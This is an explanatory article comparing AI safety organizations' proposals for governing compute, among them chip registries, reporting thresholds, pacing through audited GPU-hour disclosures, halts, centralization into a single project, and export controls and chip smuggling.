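# AI safety organizations on monitoring compute and centralizing AI development

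## What it means to monitor, restrict or centralize AI development

Compute governance is the attempt to steer artificial intelligence by controlling compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models, which comes mostly from specialized chips in data centers. Organizations that work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI broadly agree that compute is a useful point of control, but they disagree about what to do with it. Some want to monitor and regulate many competing developers. Others want to deny chips to rival countries, or to stop the most advanced training everywhere, and a few want one project to replace the competitors. Critics often say that the whole field wants one project. Whether they are right depends partly on what "monitor", "halt" and "centralize" mean, and people in the debate tend to conflate these terms.

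### Compute, FLOP and the size of a training run

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model does well at some task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, it uses. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers in the format computers use for real numbers. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip. By the estimates in Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?*, OpenAI's GPT-2 took 2.3×10^21 FLOP to train and GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25, almost 10,000 times as much.

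Developers often keep the total to themselves, so outsiders reconstruct it from the hardware:

total FLOP = number of chips × speed of each chip × utilization × seconds of training

Utilization is the share of a chip's top speed that a training run achieves. *My picture of the present in AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a worked example. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, does about 2×10^15 operations per second on low-precision numbers, so 200,000 of them do 4×10^20 per second. Running them for three months at 40% utilization gives about 1.3×10^27 FLOP.

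Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, lists the training run for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and newer models may have used more. An estimate on the LessWrong forum puts Anthropic's Mythos, a 2026 model, at about 10^27 FLOP, which would double the record if it is right, but Anthropic has not confirmed it. Where a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers compute from test scores. When its analysts checked this method on models with known totals, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to tell 10^24 from 10^26, but not to determine which of two companies first crossed a line at 10^26.

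Rules that use FLOP face two complications. First, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, so a fixed threshold catches more models every year. Second, "training compute" usually means only the final run, so a regulator who looks only at that figure can miss growth in the compute used for earlier experiments. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that GPT-5 took less compute to train than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but probably more to develop when those experiments are included.

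### Why compute is easier to control than data or algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares compute with data, algorithms and skilled people, the other inputs to AI development. It rates compute high on four properties that make something governable, and rates the other three inputs much lower.

Large compute clusters are detectable because they need a lot of power and space. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and occupies a large industrial building that needs permits and a power connection. But someone could hide a data center underground or inside a factory, and finding the building does not reveal which models run in it. Training spread over many smaller sites would also be harder to detect, if it became practical.

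Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. A person can share an algorithm with a million others and still have it, but a chip doing one company's work cannot do another's at the same time. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Exclusion is imperfect, though, and in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Isabel Juniewicz points out that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

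Compute is also quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth, whereas talent has no good unit of measurement. These figures don't show how well a developer uses the chips, which matters a great deal for pacing AI development.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips is concentrated. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced ones. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light to print the finest circuit patterns, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes them. The machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a second supplier is unlikely to appear soon.

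Chip design has become somewhat less concentrated since Sastry and colleagues wrote. They put Nvidia's share of the market for data center GPUs, the type of chip that AI mostly runs on, at over 90%. *Globalni kapacitet AI-ja udvostručuje se svakih sedam mjeseci*, from the Croatian outlet Mreža, relays more recent estimates that Nvidia supplies a little over 60% of all AI computing capacity, with Google and Amazon supplying most of the rest. These figures count different things, since Google's and Amazon's own chips are not GPUs, but a regulator now has at least three large designers to deal with. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* adds AMD and Huawei to the list.

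Ownership of AI compute, however, is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Compute is also concentrated geographically. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The US and Chinese governments could therefore regulate most of it between them.

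### What developers may do, and how many there may be

The four properties don't determine what a government should do with its control. Sastry and colleagues list a dozen possible measures, though they disagree among themselves about which are desirable. Among the ways to allocate compute, they list "changing the overall pace of AI progress" and "collaborating on a joint AI megaproject" separately, because the first concerns what a developer may do and the second concerns how many developers there may be. The comparison below covers both questions for each option in the debate.

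| Option | What may a developer do? | How many developers may there be? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Anything it could do before, while an outside body learns who has compute and what they use it for | Any number |
| Conditional permission | Train or deploy any model that meets set safety requirements | Any number |
| Pacing | Keep improving its models, at a slower rate that holds across several developers | Any number |
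| Halt | No training run or research beyond a set limit | Any number, all under the same limit |
| Chip consolidation | Anything, as long as its chips sit in known, monitored facilities | Any number |
| Centralization | The term sets no rule | Fewer than now, at the limit one |
| Single project | Whatever the project's own rules allow | One within a country or a group of member countries |

Five of the seven rows do not specify the number of developers. Export controls, government limits on selling chips or chip-making equipment to certain countries, do not fit the table well because they can reduce the number of capable developers abroad without changing the rules or the number at home.

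Real proposals combine these approaches. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that wants frontier development to stop. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would halt large training runs, allow medium-sized ones under certain conditions, and consolidate chips to make both rules enforceable. The "Compute Pause Button" in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would also block training runs above a critical size, but one way to build it is through licensing, which could let some actors exceed that size. Whether that counts as a halt or as conditional permission depends on whether anyone gets a license.

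Pacing is the hardest option to define because it requires a measure of how fast AI is progressing. Compute is the obvious candidate, but it misses improvements in how efficiently a developer uses its chips. In November 2026 OpenAI published internal figures for its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, and offered them as a basis for "future pacing efforts". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed this but raised two problems. Perplexity only covers pretraining, the first and broadest phase of training, while on his reading most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later phases. Scores are also hard to compare between companies that split text into units differently. He quotes an employee of METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities, who thinks perplexity is still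 much better than compute alone because much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from efficiency.

The number of frontier developers also depends on the compute threshold. Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, has 33 entries from about a dozen organizations, including Mistral in France, Huawei in China and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Among the models with a numerical compute estimate, only those from Anthropic and xAI exceed 10^26 FLOP. Anyone who proposes fewer developers therefore has to say how large a training run counts as frontier.

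### One data center with three tenants

Imagine a data center with 100,000 H100 chips, whose owner rents 50,000 to AI company A, 30,000 to B and 20,000 to C. AI companies commonly rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and that SpaceX, which develops its own frontier models, rents capacity to Anthropic and Google. Construction Physics gives about 100,000 H100-equivalents as typical for an AI data center, while the largest known one has 1.5 million. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, puts the world total at about 20 million AI chips, so this data center would hold half of one percent of them.

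With the formula above and 40% utilization, the whole building could do about 6×10^26 FLOP in 90 days, slightly more than training Grok 4 took. Using only its own share, A could do about 3×10^26, B about 2×10^26 and C about 1×10^26.

Under monitoring, the owner reports to an outside body that A ran one job on 50,000 chips for 90 days, and what kind of job it was. A, B and C continue as before.

Under conditional permission, each company has to meet the requirements before it trains or deploys a model, for instance by showing that the finished model would be hard to steal. If B fails, it uses its chips for other work until it passes, while A and C go ahead. The rule doesn't limit the number of companies, but it could still reduce it, since C has the least money to spend on compliance.

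Pacing might limit each developer's next training run to twice the size of its last, in a field where fivefold growth a year is normal. Sastry and colleagues describe two cruder methods that control the chip supply. A government could cap how many AI chips manufacturers make each year, or it could buy most of the new ones and release them gradually, much as OPEC tries to manage the oil supply. All three companies keep training in either case. A cap would raise chip prices, though, which would probably affect C first, and Sastry and colleagues warn that the increase could price some actors out of the market.

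A halt stops all three at the same compute threshold. MIRI's draft treaty sets it at 10^24 FLOP, which A would reach after about seven hours on its 50,000 chips, B after twelve and C after seventeen. If the halt covers only training, they can keep selling access to their existing models. MIRI's own idea of a halt also covers deploying frontier systems, and that would hurt them much more.

Chip consolidation changes almost nothing for the three companies, because their chips are already in one large, visible data center. The owner lets inspectors in and may not ship chips out unannounced. A fourth company, D, now has to move its 5,000 chips from a warehouse across town into a monitored building. If D chooses the same data center, that data center will have four tenants instead of three. Consolidation therefore puts chips in fewer places without necessarily reducing the number of companies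 that control them.

Centralization happens if A buys B and C, or if the government makes them merge. One developer then has all 100,000 chips. This does not limit training, and the largest run the building can support doubles from 3×10^26 to 6×10^26 FLOP. Buying only C would also be centralization, with two developers left.

A single project would go further. A national or multinational body would take over the lease and do all frontier development in its territory. A, B and C would stop training frontier models and might instead sell products built on the project's model. Whoever governs the project would decide how large its training runs get.

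### Two hard cases

After the halt, the three companies operate under the harshest restriction of all, but there are still three of them. Enforcing a worldwide halt may require an authority that can inspect every large data center. If that authority develops no AI, it does not reduce the number of developers. It could still be a dangerous concentration of power, which Sastry and colleagues list among the risks of compute governance generally. That concern is about who enforces the rules, and it also applies to a monitoring regime with fifty companies, which would need inspectors too.

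A single national project would centralize AI development without capping it. MIRI's research agenda, which describes four possible futures for AI, therefore treats a "US National Project" and a "Halt" as separate scenarios. In the first, the US government runs one project, with no ceiling on what it trains, and races to build advanced AI and gain unilateral control over its development worldwide. MIRI takes this scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It grants that a national project would make safeguards easier to impose and limit the spread of dangerous models. But it rates the risk of losing control of the AI as high, the same as for lightly regulated private companies, and as low under a halt. MIRI favors a halt, but the two policies are different even if its ratings are wrong.

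The two questions also allow answers in between. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, the research organization Forethought treats centralization purely as a question of how many projects there should be, and very tentatively judges that one would be worse than several. AGI here means AI that matches humans across most tasks. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is about what rules a good project would have. One answer, in Forethought's *Article Series*, combines a single international project with a partial halt. The project would limit only the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that does AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting.

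### Who counts as the AI safety community

"AI safety community" here means people and organizations whose stated work is to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The contentious part of this definition is that it includes safety staff at frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level.

There is a decent case for including lab staff, because they wrote one of the field's main texts on compute together with outside researchers. When the paper was published, Girish Sastry worked at OpenAI, Lennart Heim was at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organization outside the labs, and some of their co-authors worked at universities. The paper includes a disclaimer that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by the author's employer. It is therefore evidence of what some OpenAI staff were thinking about in 2024, not of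 OpenAI policy.

Others see the labs as the problem. MIRI names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as companies trying to build systems that exceed humans at most cognitive tasks, and it considers the default course of that work unacceptably likely to end in human extinction. On that view, it is odd to count these companies as safety organizations, and some recent events have made it odder. In October 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #190* that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers without a good explanation, and he called the safety culture at the labs broken. Later that month, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, he remarked in *AI #192* on how its message to investors differed from its other rhetoric. He is one commentator, though a closely informed one, and safety researchers at a lab can be sincere even if its safety culture is broken.

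How the safety community is defined affects any count of who supports what. If it includes OpenAI as a company, the community's supporters of pacing include the developer that used the most compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch's median estimate. If it includes only OpenAI's safety staff, the company's proposals are evidence about the industry, and its researchers' views have to come from what they write under their own names.

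## Monitoring compute across many developers

The fullest case for monitoring compute is a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues. Of its nineteen authors, four list the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) as an affiliation, two list institutes at Oxford, and five list OpenAI, so it is only partly an academic paper. They argue that governments can use compute to see who is building advanced AI, steer resources toward some uses and away from others, and enforce rules, but they do not prescribe a policy.

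Monitoring compute helps governments see what AI developers are doing. A government cannot punish a company for breaking a safety law if it never learns about the violation, and two countries are unlikely to keep an agreement that neither can check. Sastry and colleagues also point to the Cold War, when mistaken estimates of Soviet missile strength created political pressure in the United States to build more missiles. Large compute investments that outsiders cannot inspect might have a similar effect, although Sastry and colleagues concede that transparency could make a race worse in some cases.

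### Chip registries and reports of large training runs

In the earlier example, a data center owner rents 100,000 H100 chips to companies A, B and C, while company D keeps 5,000 chips in a warehouse across town. Public information, such as satellite photographs of large buildings, gives a regulator a rough start. But most large data centers hold ordinary computers, not AI chips, so a photograph isn't enough to tell what is inside.

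A chip registry would record who owns each advanced AI chip. Chip makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, and auditors could use the records to find diverted chips and decide who is liable. Each chip would need an identifier that is hard to fake, and how to add one cheaply without damaging the chip is still an open question. Sastry and colleagues worry less about unregistered "ghost chips", because a secret factory for advanced chips would be extremely hard to build.

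With a registry, the regulator learns that the landlord owns 100,000 chips and D owns 5,000, but it learns nothing about A, B and C, who own none. A registry that begins with new sales would also miss the roughly 20 million existing AI chips, unless their owners declare them.

Under a reporting duty, the developer or the cloud provider also tells the regulator about the training run. The United States had such a duty for a while under Executive Order 14110, from October 2023, which required companies to notify the government before a frontier training run, report large computing clusters, and share the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained on biological sequence data, which might help someone design a biological weapon. A, B and C would each have crossed 10^26 by using all their chips for 90 days, while D would have needed about 290 days.

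Keep the Future Human notes that the US government has since rescinded the order. The essay proposes a new registration requirement starting at 10^25 FLOP, a threshold that about a dozen organizations had crossed by mid-2025.

The burden of a reporting requirement depends on what a training run above the threshold costs. Sastry and colleagues say that 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million at the cloud prices of the time. That looks too low given their own inputs, which are an H100 that performs 990 trillion operations per second, costs $5.60 per hour, and runs at 30% utilization. With those inputs, 10^26 operations take about 94 million chip-hours and cost a little over $500 million. The $100 million figure fits a run of 2×10^25 operations, the size of GPT-4's. At either cost, no university lab would exceed the threshold by accident.

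A reporting duty is weak because it uses training compute as a stand-in for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering and released in September 2024. It does better on many tasks when it has more computing time to answer. The smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and math, and it almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Caparelli Piochi, in *The Inference Gap*, also treats the compute used to run a model, rather than to train it, as a limit on rules about training.

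Counting the FLOP is hard too. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the compute used to produce artificial training data, or compute repeated after a run crashed and restarted from an earlier point. They also ask what to count if a model keeps learning after release, since all its use might then count as training. Lawmakers have to choose among the possible answers, and companies near the threshold will prefer the ones that keep them under it. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, see the same ambiguities as loopholes and propose seven principles for an accounting standard that would be harder to game.

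Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach any given level of capability every year, so a fixed compute threshold misses increasingly capable models. They argue that the most capable models of any year will probably still come from the few companies with the most compute, as long as using more compute keeps producing better models. This argument works if the regulator cares about the most capable models, but not if the danger comes from a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help design a pathogen, because small developers will eventually reach it.

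### Customer checks and audits

Most AI development happens on rented chips, so a regulator needs cloud providers' help to identify the developers. Under a "know your customer" rule, a provider identifies customers who rent large amounts of compute and reports the largest ones. This need not be very intrusive, because providers bill by the chip-hour and already know how many chips a customer uses, of what type, and how the chips connect to each other. In the example, the provider would now report A, B and C by name. If one of their models caused harm, the regulator would also know whom to call to shut it down.

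Customer checks miss any developer that owns its hardware, like D. They can also miss a customer who rents through an intermediary or splits an order among several providers, unless the providers share information.

The newest American rule of this kind covers data centers abroad. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* explains that suppliers have needed a US license since November 2026 to send chips to any foreign data center that gives Chinese companies more than about 760 H100s' worth of compute. If a data center won't answer questions about its customers, the rule treats it as potentially in violation. At 40% utilization, 760 H100s do about 5×10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a twentieth of the old reporting threshold. The rule doesn't yet cover Chinese firms that rent inside the United States, and ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it.

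The regulator may now know where the chips are and who uses them, but not what they are used for. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its Scientific Advisory Board, lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. The amount is easier to verify than the allocation, because a chip receives only a stream of very low-level instructions, which reveal little about the purpose of the work. A regulator who read everything would also expose the private data of the tenants and their users.

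Some monitoring methods are less invasive. A cluster that serves customers needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site, so traffic patterns help tell them apart. Developers could also keep cryptographic logs of their work, possibly using mechanisms on the chips, and show them to inspectors later. Sastry and colleagues describe such methods as nascent.

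An auditor who examines a developer learns things that chip counts cannot show, such as what a finished model can do and how well the company protects it from theft. Sastry and colleagues think that trustworthy reports combined with outside audits could eventually assure a regulator that nobody is building an excessively risky frontier model. But an audit covers only developers the regulator has already found. Compute monitoring would have missed AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, which reached superhuman performance on less than 10^23 FLOP. It would also have missed the researchers who used one chip and $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model Meta had released publicly.

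### What Sastry and colleagues warn about

The four measures produce a great deal of information, and Sastry and colleagues devote a chapter to the risks. They worry about privacy because so much of life runs on computers that records of computation can reveal almost anything about a person. Commercial secrets are at risk as well. A regulator who knows every frontier lab's training plans becomes an attractive target for spies, and an employee who leaves the regulator for one of the labs takes some of that knowledge with them. A leak could reveal how much competitors would need to spend to copy a model, which would speed up the spread of capabilities that the regulator wanted to slow.

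They treat the concentration of power as a separate danger. In their view, control over computation is fairly widely distributed today, and central authority over large amounts of it would change that. Companies could capture the regulator and use it for their own ends, and remote shutdown mechanisms could fall into the wrong hands. Centralized power has also suppressed dissent or led to bad economic decisions many times in the past.

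The proposed safeguards mostly work by keeping the scope of regulation narrow. Governments would leave consumer hardware and ordinary chips alone, which is feasible because data-center AI chips made up only about one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022. They would use privacy-preserving technology where they can. Ideally, an inspector would learn only whether a computation complied with the rules, a single bit of information. Controls on compute would apply only to harms too large to fix or compensate afterwards, and regulators would review their thresholds at least once a year. The law would limit what regulators may demand and provide for public comment on new rules, protection for whistleblowers, and review by the courts.

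None of this commits the paper to favoring fewer developers. It does discuss a joint international project, often called a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, and argues that several countries could share the cost and that securing one developer might be more efficient than securing many. But the project is one of a dozen illustrations, and the paper explicitly does not recommend adopting it. The paper also notes that separate teams making separate bets on safety might learn faster. It warns, more strongly than it says anything in the project's favor, that the project could be one of the most radical expansions of the power of international organizations in history, and that in the worst case an oppressive government could end up with a monopoly on the technology.

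Other measures they discuss would let more people build AI, including subsidized compute for universities and nonprofits and reserved capacity for countries in the Global South. The paper is therefore poor evidence that academic supporters of compute governance want centralization. It is also not evidence that they are united against it, because its authors disagree about which measures are desirable.

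### An audit treaty and a rule for companies

The Existential Risk Observatory, a donation-funded group that works on extinction risk, proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, which it set out in a 2025 paper. Every developer above a compute threshold would have to pass audits of its models, information security and internal governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risk became unacceptable. The group thinks the treaty should ideally cover private, public and military projects, and that it can't work without both the United States and China.

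This approach grants conditional permission and includes the power to halt. It does not limit the number of developers, so fifty companies could train above the threshold if all of them passed.

The weak point is deciding what counts as "unacceptable". The Existential Risk Observatory points to nuclear power, where the US regulator set a goal of less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 reactor-years. Engineers can estimate how often cores will be damaged from the failure rates of pumps and valves. No one has comparable data on how AI systems escape control, so the institutes would have to rely on judgment, and a country whose company had to stop might suspect the others of bad faith. The group also says that if many actors end up with powerful AI, safety may depend on whether defense is easier than attack, and that little work has gone into finding out.

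In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers as companies instead of to particular models. The law might cover companies based on how much they spend each year on AI research and development, or on compute. Finance and insurance are already regulated this way because risky products in those industries change faster than lawmakers can list them. Such a law would probably cover five to ten American firms.

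A rule about companies would cover everything OpenAI builds, including o1-mini, which a rule about models would miss. It could also cover risks that don't come from any single model, such as an employee sabotaging internal safety systems or the theft of a secret algorithm. And it avoids most of the questions about how to count compute, because a company that spends billions a year on AI research is over the threshold whether or not the compute from a crashed run counts.

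The drawback is that a small company with a dangerous model escapes the requirements until it grows. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that other kinds of regulation should keep some role. They take no position on how strict the requirements should be, so their design could include anything from a yearly report to a license. Both are legal and policy writers, and Dean Ball later joined the White House science office. It would be a stretch to count their proposal as the view of a safety organization.

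### Counting GPU-hours by purpose

An auditor who visits a company still needs to know what its chips were doing. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose tracking this through bookkeeping in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. They wrote the paper for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and favors slowing it. Their scheme has four steps.

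The company first logs every job on its chips, recording the user, chip type, time, and model or data involved. It then converts the different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs by purpose. The most important category is "capabilities" work, which covers anything that makes AI more capable: experimenting with algorithms, producing or filtering data, training new models, and running existing models in support of any of these. A job that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities work.

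In the third step, the company would publish the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects that it labeled as non-capabilities work. Each project would be drawn at random with probability proportional to its compute. If a tenth of the compute under that label were really capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabeled project about 96% of the time, though a reader would still have to recognize it from the description. Finally, an independent auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry real legal liability, and suggest that companies start by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

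They illustrate the scheme with two invented disclosures, which Larsen and Dean (2026) itemize in the version on the project's blog:

| Use of compute | Without pacing | With pacing |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% | about 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
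| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The top two rows add up to 66% in one case and 20% in the other. If company A, with its 50,000 chips, went from the first share to the second, it would use about 10,000 chips for capabilities instead of about 33,000. It would keep all its chips, and 2.7 times as many would serve ordinary customers. It would be easier to persuade a company to accept this plan than a halt, since much of the compute it moves off research can earn money.

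Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, gives two reasons to count all research compute and not only training runs. The first is that if a regulator delays training runs but not experiments, better algorithms pile up unused, and progress jumps when the next run starts. In the meantime, someone might steal the algorithms. The second is that a company can break almost any rule, short of one that switches off its chips, by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. An auditor therefore has to confirm both that the monitored compute is used as the company claims and that the company has no other compute. Lifland reports medium confidence in these arguments.

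The scheme depends on distinguishing capabilities work from other work, but the line between them is blurry. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a deliberately broad definition because they would rather count a harmless project as capabilities work than miss one that advances capabilities. They reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because they think companies should be able to use their remaining compute for safety research and for serving the public.

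Dean and Larsen judge the basic version of their method too easy to cheat to verify a slowdown. With stronger auditing, they argue, the error could stay at around 6% even if a company tried hard to deceive the auditor. If the 6% is a share of all the company's compute, a company that reports 20% could really be at 26%, nearly a third more research than it admits. If it is a share of the reported figure, the true value is at most about 21%. Both are far below 66%, so an audit that good would catch a company that ignored the limit altogether, though perhaps not one that exceeded it slightly. The 6% is their own estimate for a proposed system, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

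They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very fast progress driven by AI that improves AI) by about a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up something more durable, possibly MIRI's plan for a halt. They see disclosure by many developers as a step toward a stricter regime. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes the same tool but is much less alarmed. It would first define thresholds at which automated AI research becomes dangerous, and would have companies shift compute toward safer work or wider use of existing AI only if they cross one.

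### Does oversight centralize AI as a side effect?

None of these proposals sets a maximum number of developers. The objection is that they would reduce it anyway. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2023 that plans to license advanced models would concentrate power, and Sastry and colleagues cite him when they describe the risks of central control over compute. The full argument needs four premises:

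1. Complying with oversight has a large fixed cost, for logging systems, security, lawyers and auditors.
2. A fixed cost weighs more on a small developer than on a large one, so some small developers leave the frontier and others never reach it.
3. The large companies that remain have the money and staff to influence the regulator, and will use them to keep rivals out.
4. The regulator gains power of its own, because it knows every company's secrets and may be able to stop any of them.

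If these hold, frontier AI ends up in fewer hands although nobody chose that outcome.

Supporters of oversight have a good answer to concerns about cost, as long as the threshold stays at the frontier. A company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one training run can afford an auditor, and universities and start-ups are nowhere near the threshold. The price of frontier training already excludes almost everyone, and a few large companies came to own most of the world's AI compute with little oversight of this kind. But as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, a fixed FLOP threshold covers more companies as compute gets cheaper. If a legislature set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and never updated it, the rules would eventually apply to firms that can't easily bear them.

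A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities has a centralizing effect that a better threshold would not remove. Under a 20% cap, company A could use 10,000 of its 50,000 chips for capabilities research, and company C could use 4,000 of its 20,000. C could no longer try to catch up by putting nearly all its chips into research. It would stay at two-fifths of A's research compute until it bought more chips, and it would have to find customers or safety projects for the others. Dean and Larsen consider applying the regime only to frontier companies, which would leave a challenger unrestricted until it got close to the frontier. From then on, the cap would protect the companies already ahead.

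The objection about regulatory capture is harder to answer. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, requires that no measure it recommends create an apparatus that someone could misuse to concentrate power in a few companies. This shows that some supporters of pacing take the problem seriously, but the requirement doesn't stop companies from lobbying. Simpler rules might help more. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* favors limits on compute allocation partly because judgments about risk are subjective, which makes them easier for a malicious or incompetent government to abuse. An official checking a percentage has less room to favor a company than one deciding which company is safe enough.

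Westover and Sheffield suggest another partial reply. Under their definition, serving outside customers doesn't count against the limit, and one reason they give is that outside access spreads power. Pacing would push compute from secret internal research toward public use, so more people would have access to the best available models. But the lab would set the terms and could withdraw access, and the number of organizations deciding what to build would not change.

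How much power the regulator gains depends on what it may forbid. If companies publish their compute figures and private auditors check them, competitors and the public learn roughly what the government learns, and the government cannot stop anyone with that information alone. Under the Existential Risk Observatory's proposed treaty, by contrast, safety institutes could halt a company's work. The safeguards that Sastry and colleagues recommend, such as court review, exist within a single country, whereas the treaty would require Washington and Beijing to accept the same arbiter.

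## RAND and CNAS on controlling who gets AI chips

Besides monitoring compute or centralizing AI development, a government can use compute for exclusion, which means deciding who may have advanced chips at all. Export controls are the main form of exclusion. The government refuses chips to certain buyers, usually by country, and leaves everyone else largely free to use theirs. Suppose the data center with three tenants were in Malaysia, and company C had a parent company in Beijing. Monitoring would record C's 20,000 chips, and a single project would absorb all three companies. Exclusion would cut off C and leave A and B alone. Under the US rule of November 2026 on foreign data centers, the owner would need a license to keep C as a customer, because C's share is about 26 times the limit.

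The American think tanks RAND and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) have studied how a government might enforce limits on who gets AI chips. CNAS specializes in national security, while RAND does research for policymakers on a much wider range of subjects. Both treat catastrophic risk from AI as one security problem among several, which puts them on the edge of the AI safety community, though some of their authors are well inside it. Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the main paper on compute governance with Sastry, has since written for CNAS. Erich Grunewald, who worked on CNAS's smuggling estimates, researches compute governance at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

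### How many chips get smuggled into China

Excluding buyers only works if they can't get chips some other way. CNAS (2023) published an estimate that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year if they tried. The estimate is based on possible smuggling routes and how well the US government and large exporters could police them. The paper put an acceptable number at tens or hundreds a year, well below what a single AI lab needs.

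In CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with random inputs from plausible ranges and records the spread of results. In the model, some smugglers use shell companies to buy small batches from resellers in third countries and re-export them. Others set up a real cloud company abroad, place large orders with server builders or chip makers, and send part of each order to China. Grunewald and Fist based inputs such as the number of these front companies and the size of their orders on real data where they could find any.

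Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although they call this data patchy and probably unreliable. Six news outlets had separately reported large-scale smuggling, including one $120 million order for servers with 2,400 H100s.

The true number of smuggled chips could be far above or below 140,000. The model extrapolates from known cases, so its estimate will be too low if reporters mostly hear about careless smugglers, and too high if the people they interview exaggerate. Epoch AI nevertheless judges that the 2023 prediction of larger smuggling efforts seems to have come true. If all 140,000 chips were H100s in one data center, they could do between 4×10^26 and 9×10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization, depending on numerical precision. That is roughly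 the compute used to train Grok 4, though smugglers' customers are presumably more scattered. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smuggled chips provided 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range from 1% to 40%.

Smuggling is also not the only way around the export controls. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, cites allegations that Huawei used front companies to get more than 2 million chips from TSMC. Tracking Nvidia's exports would not address purchases like these.

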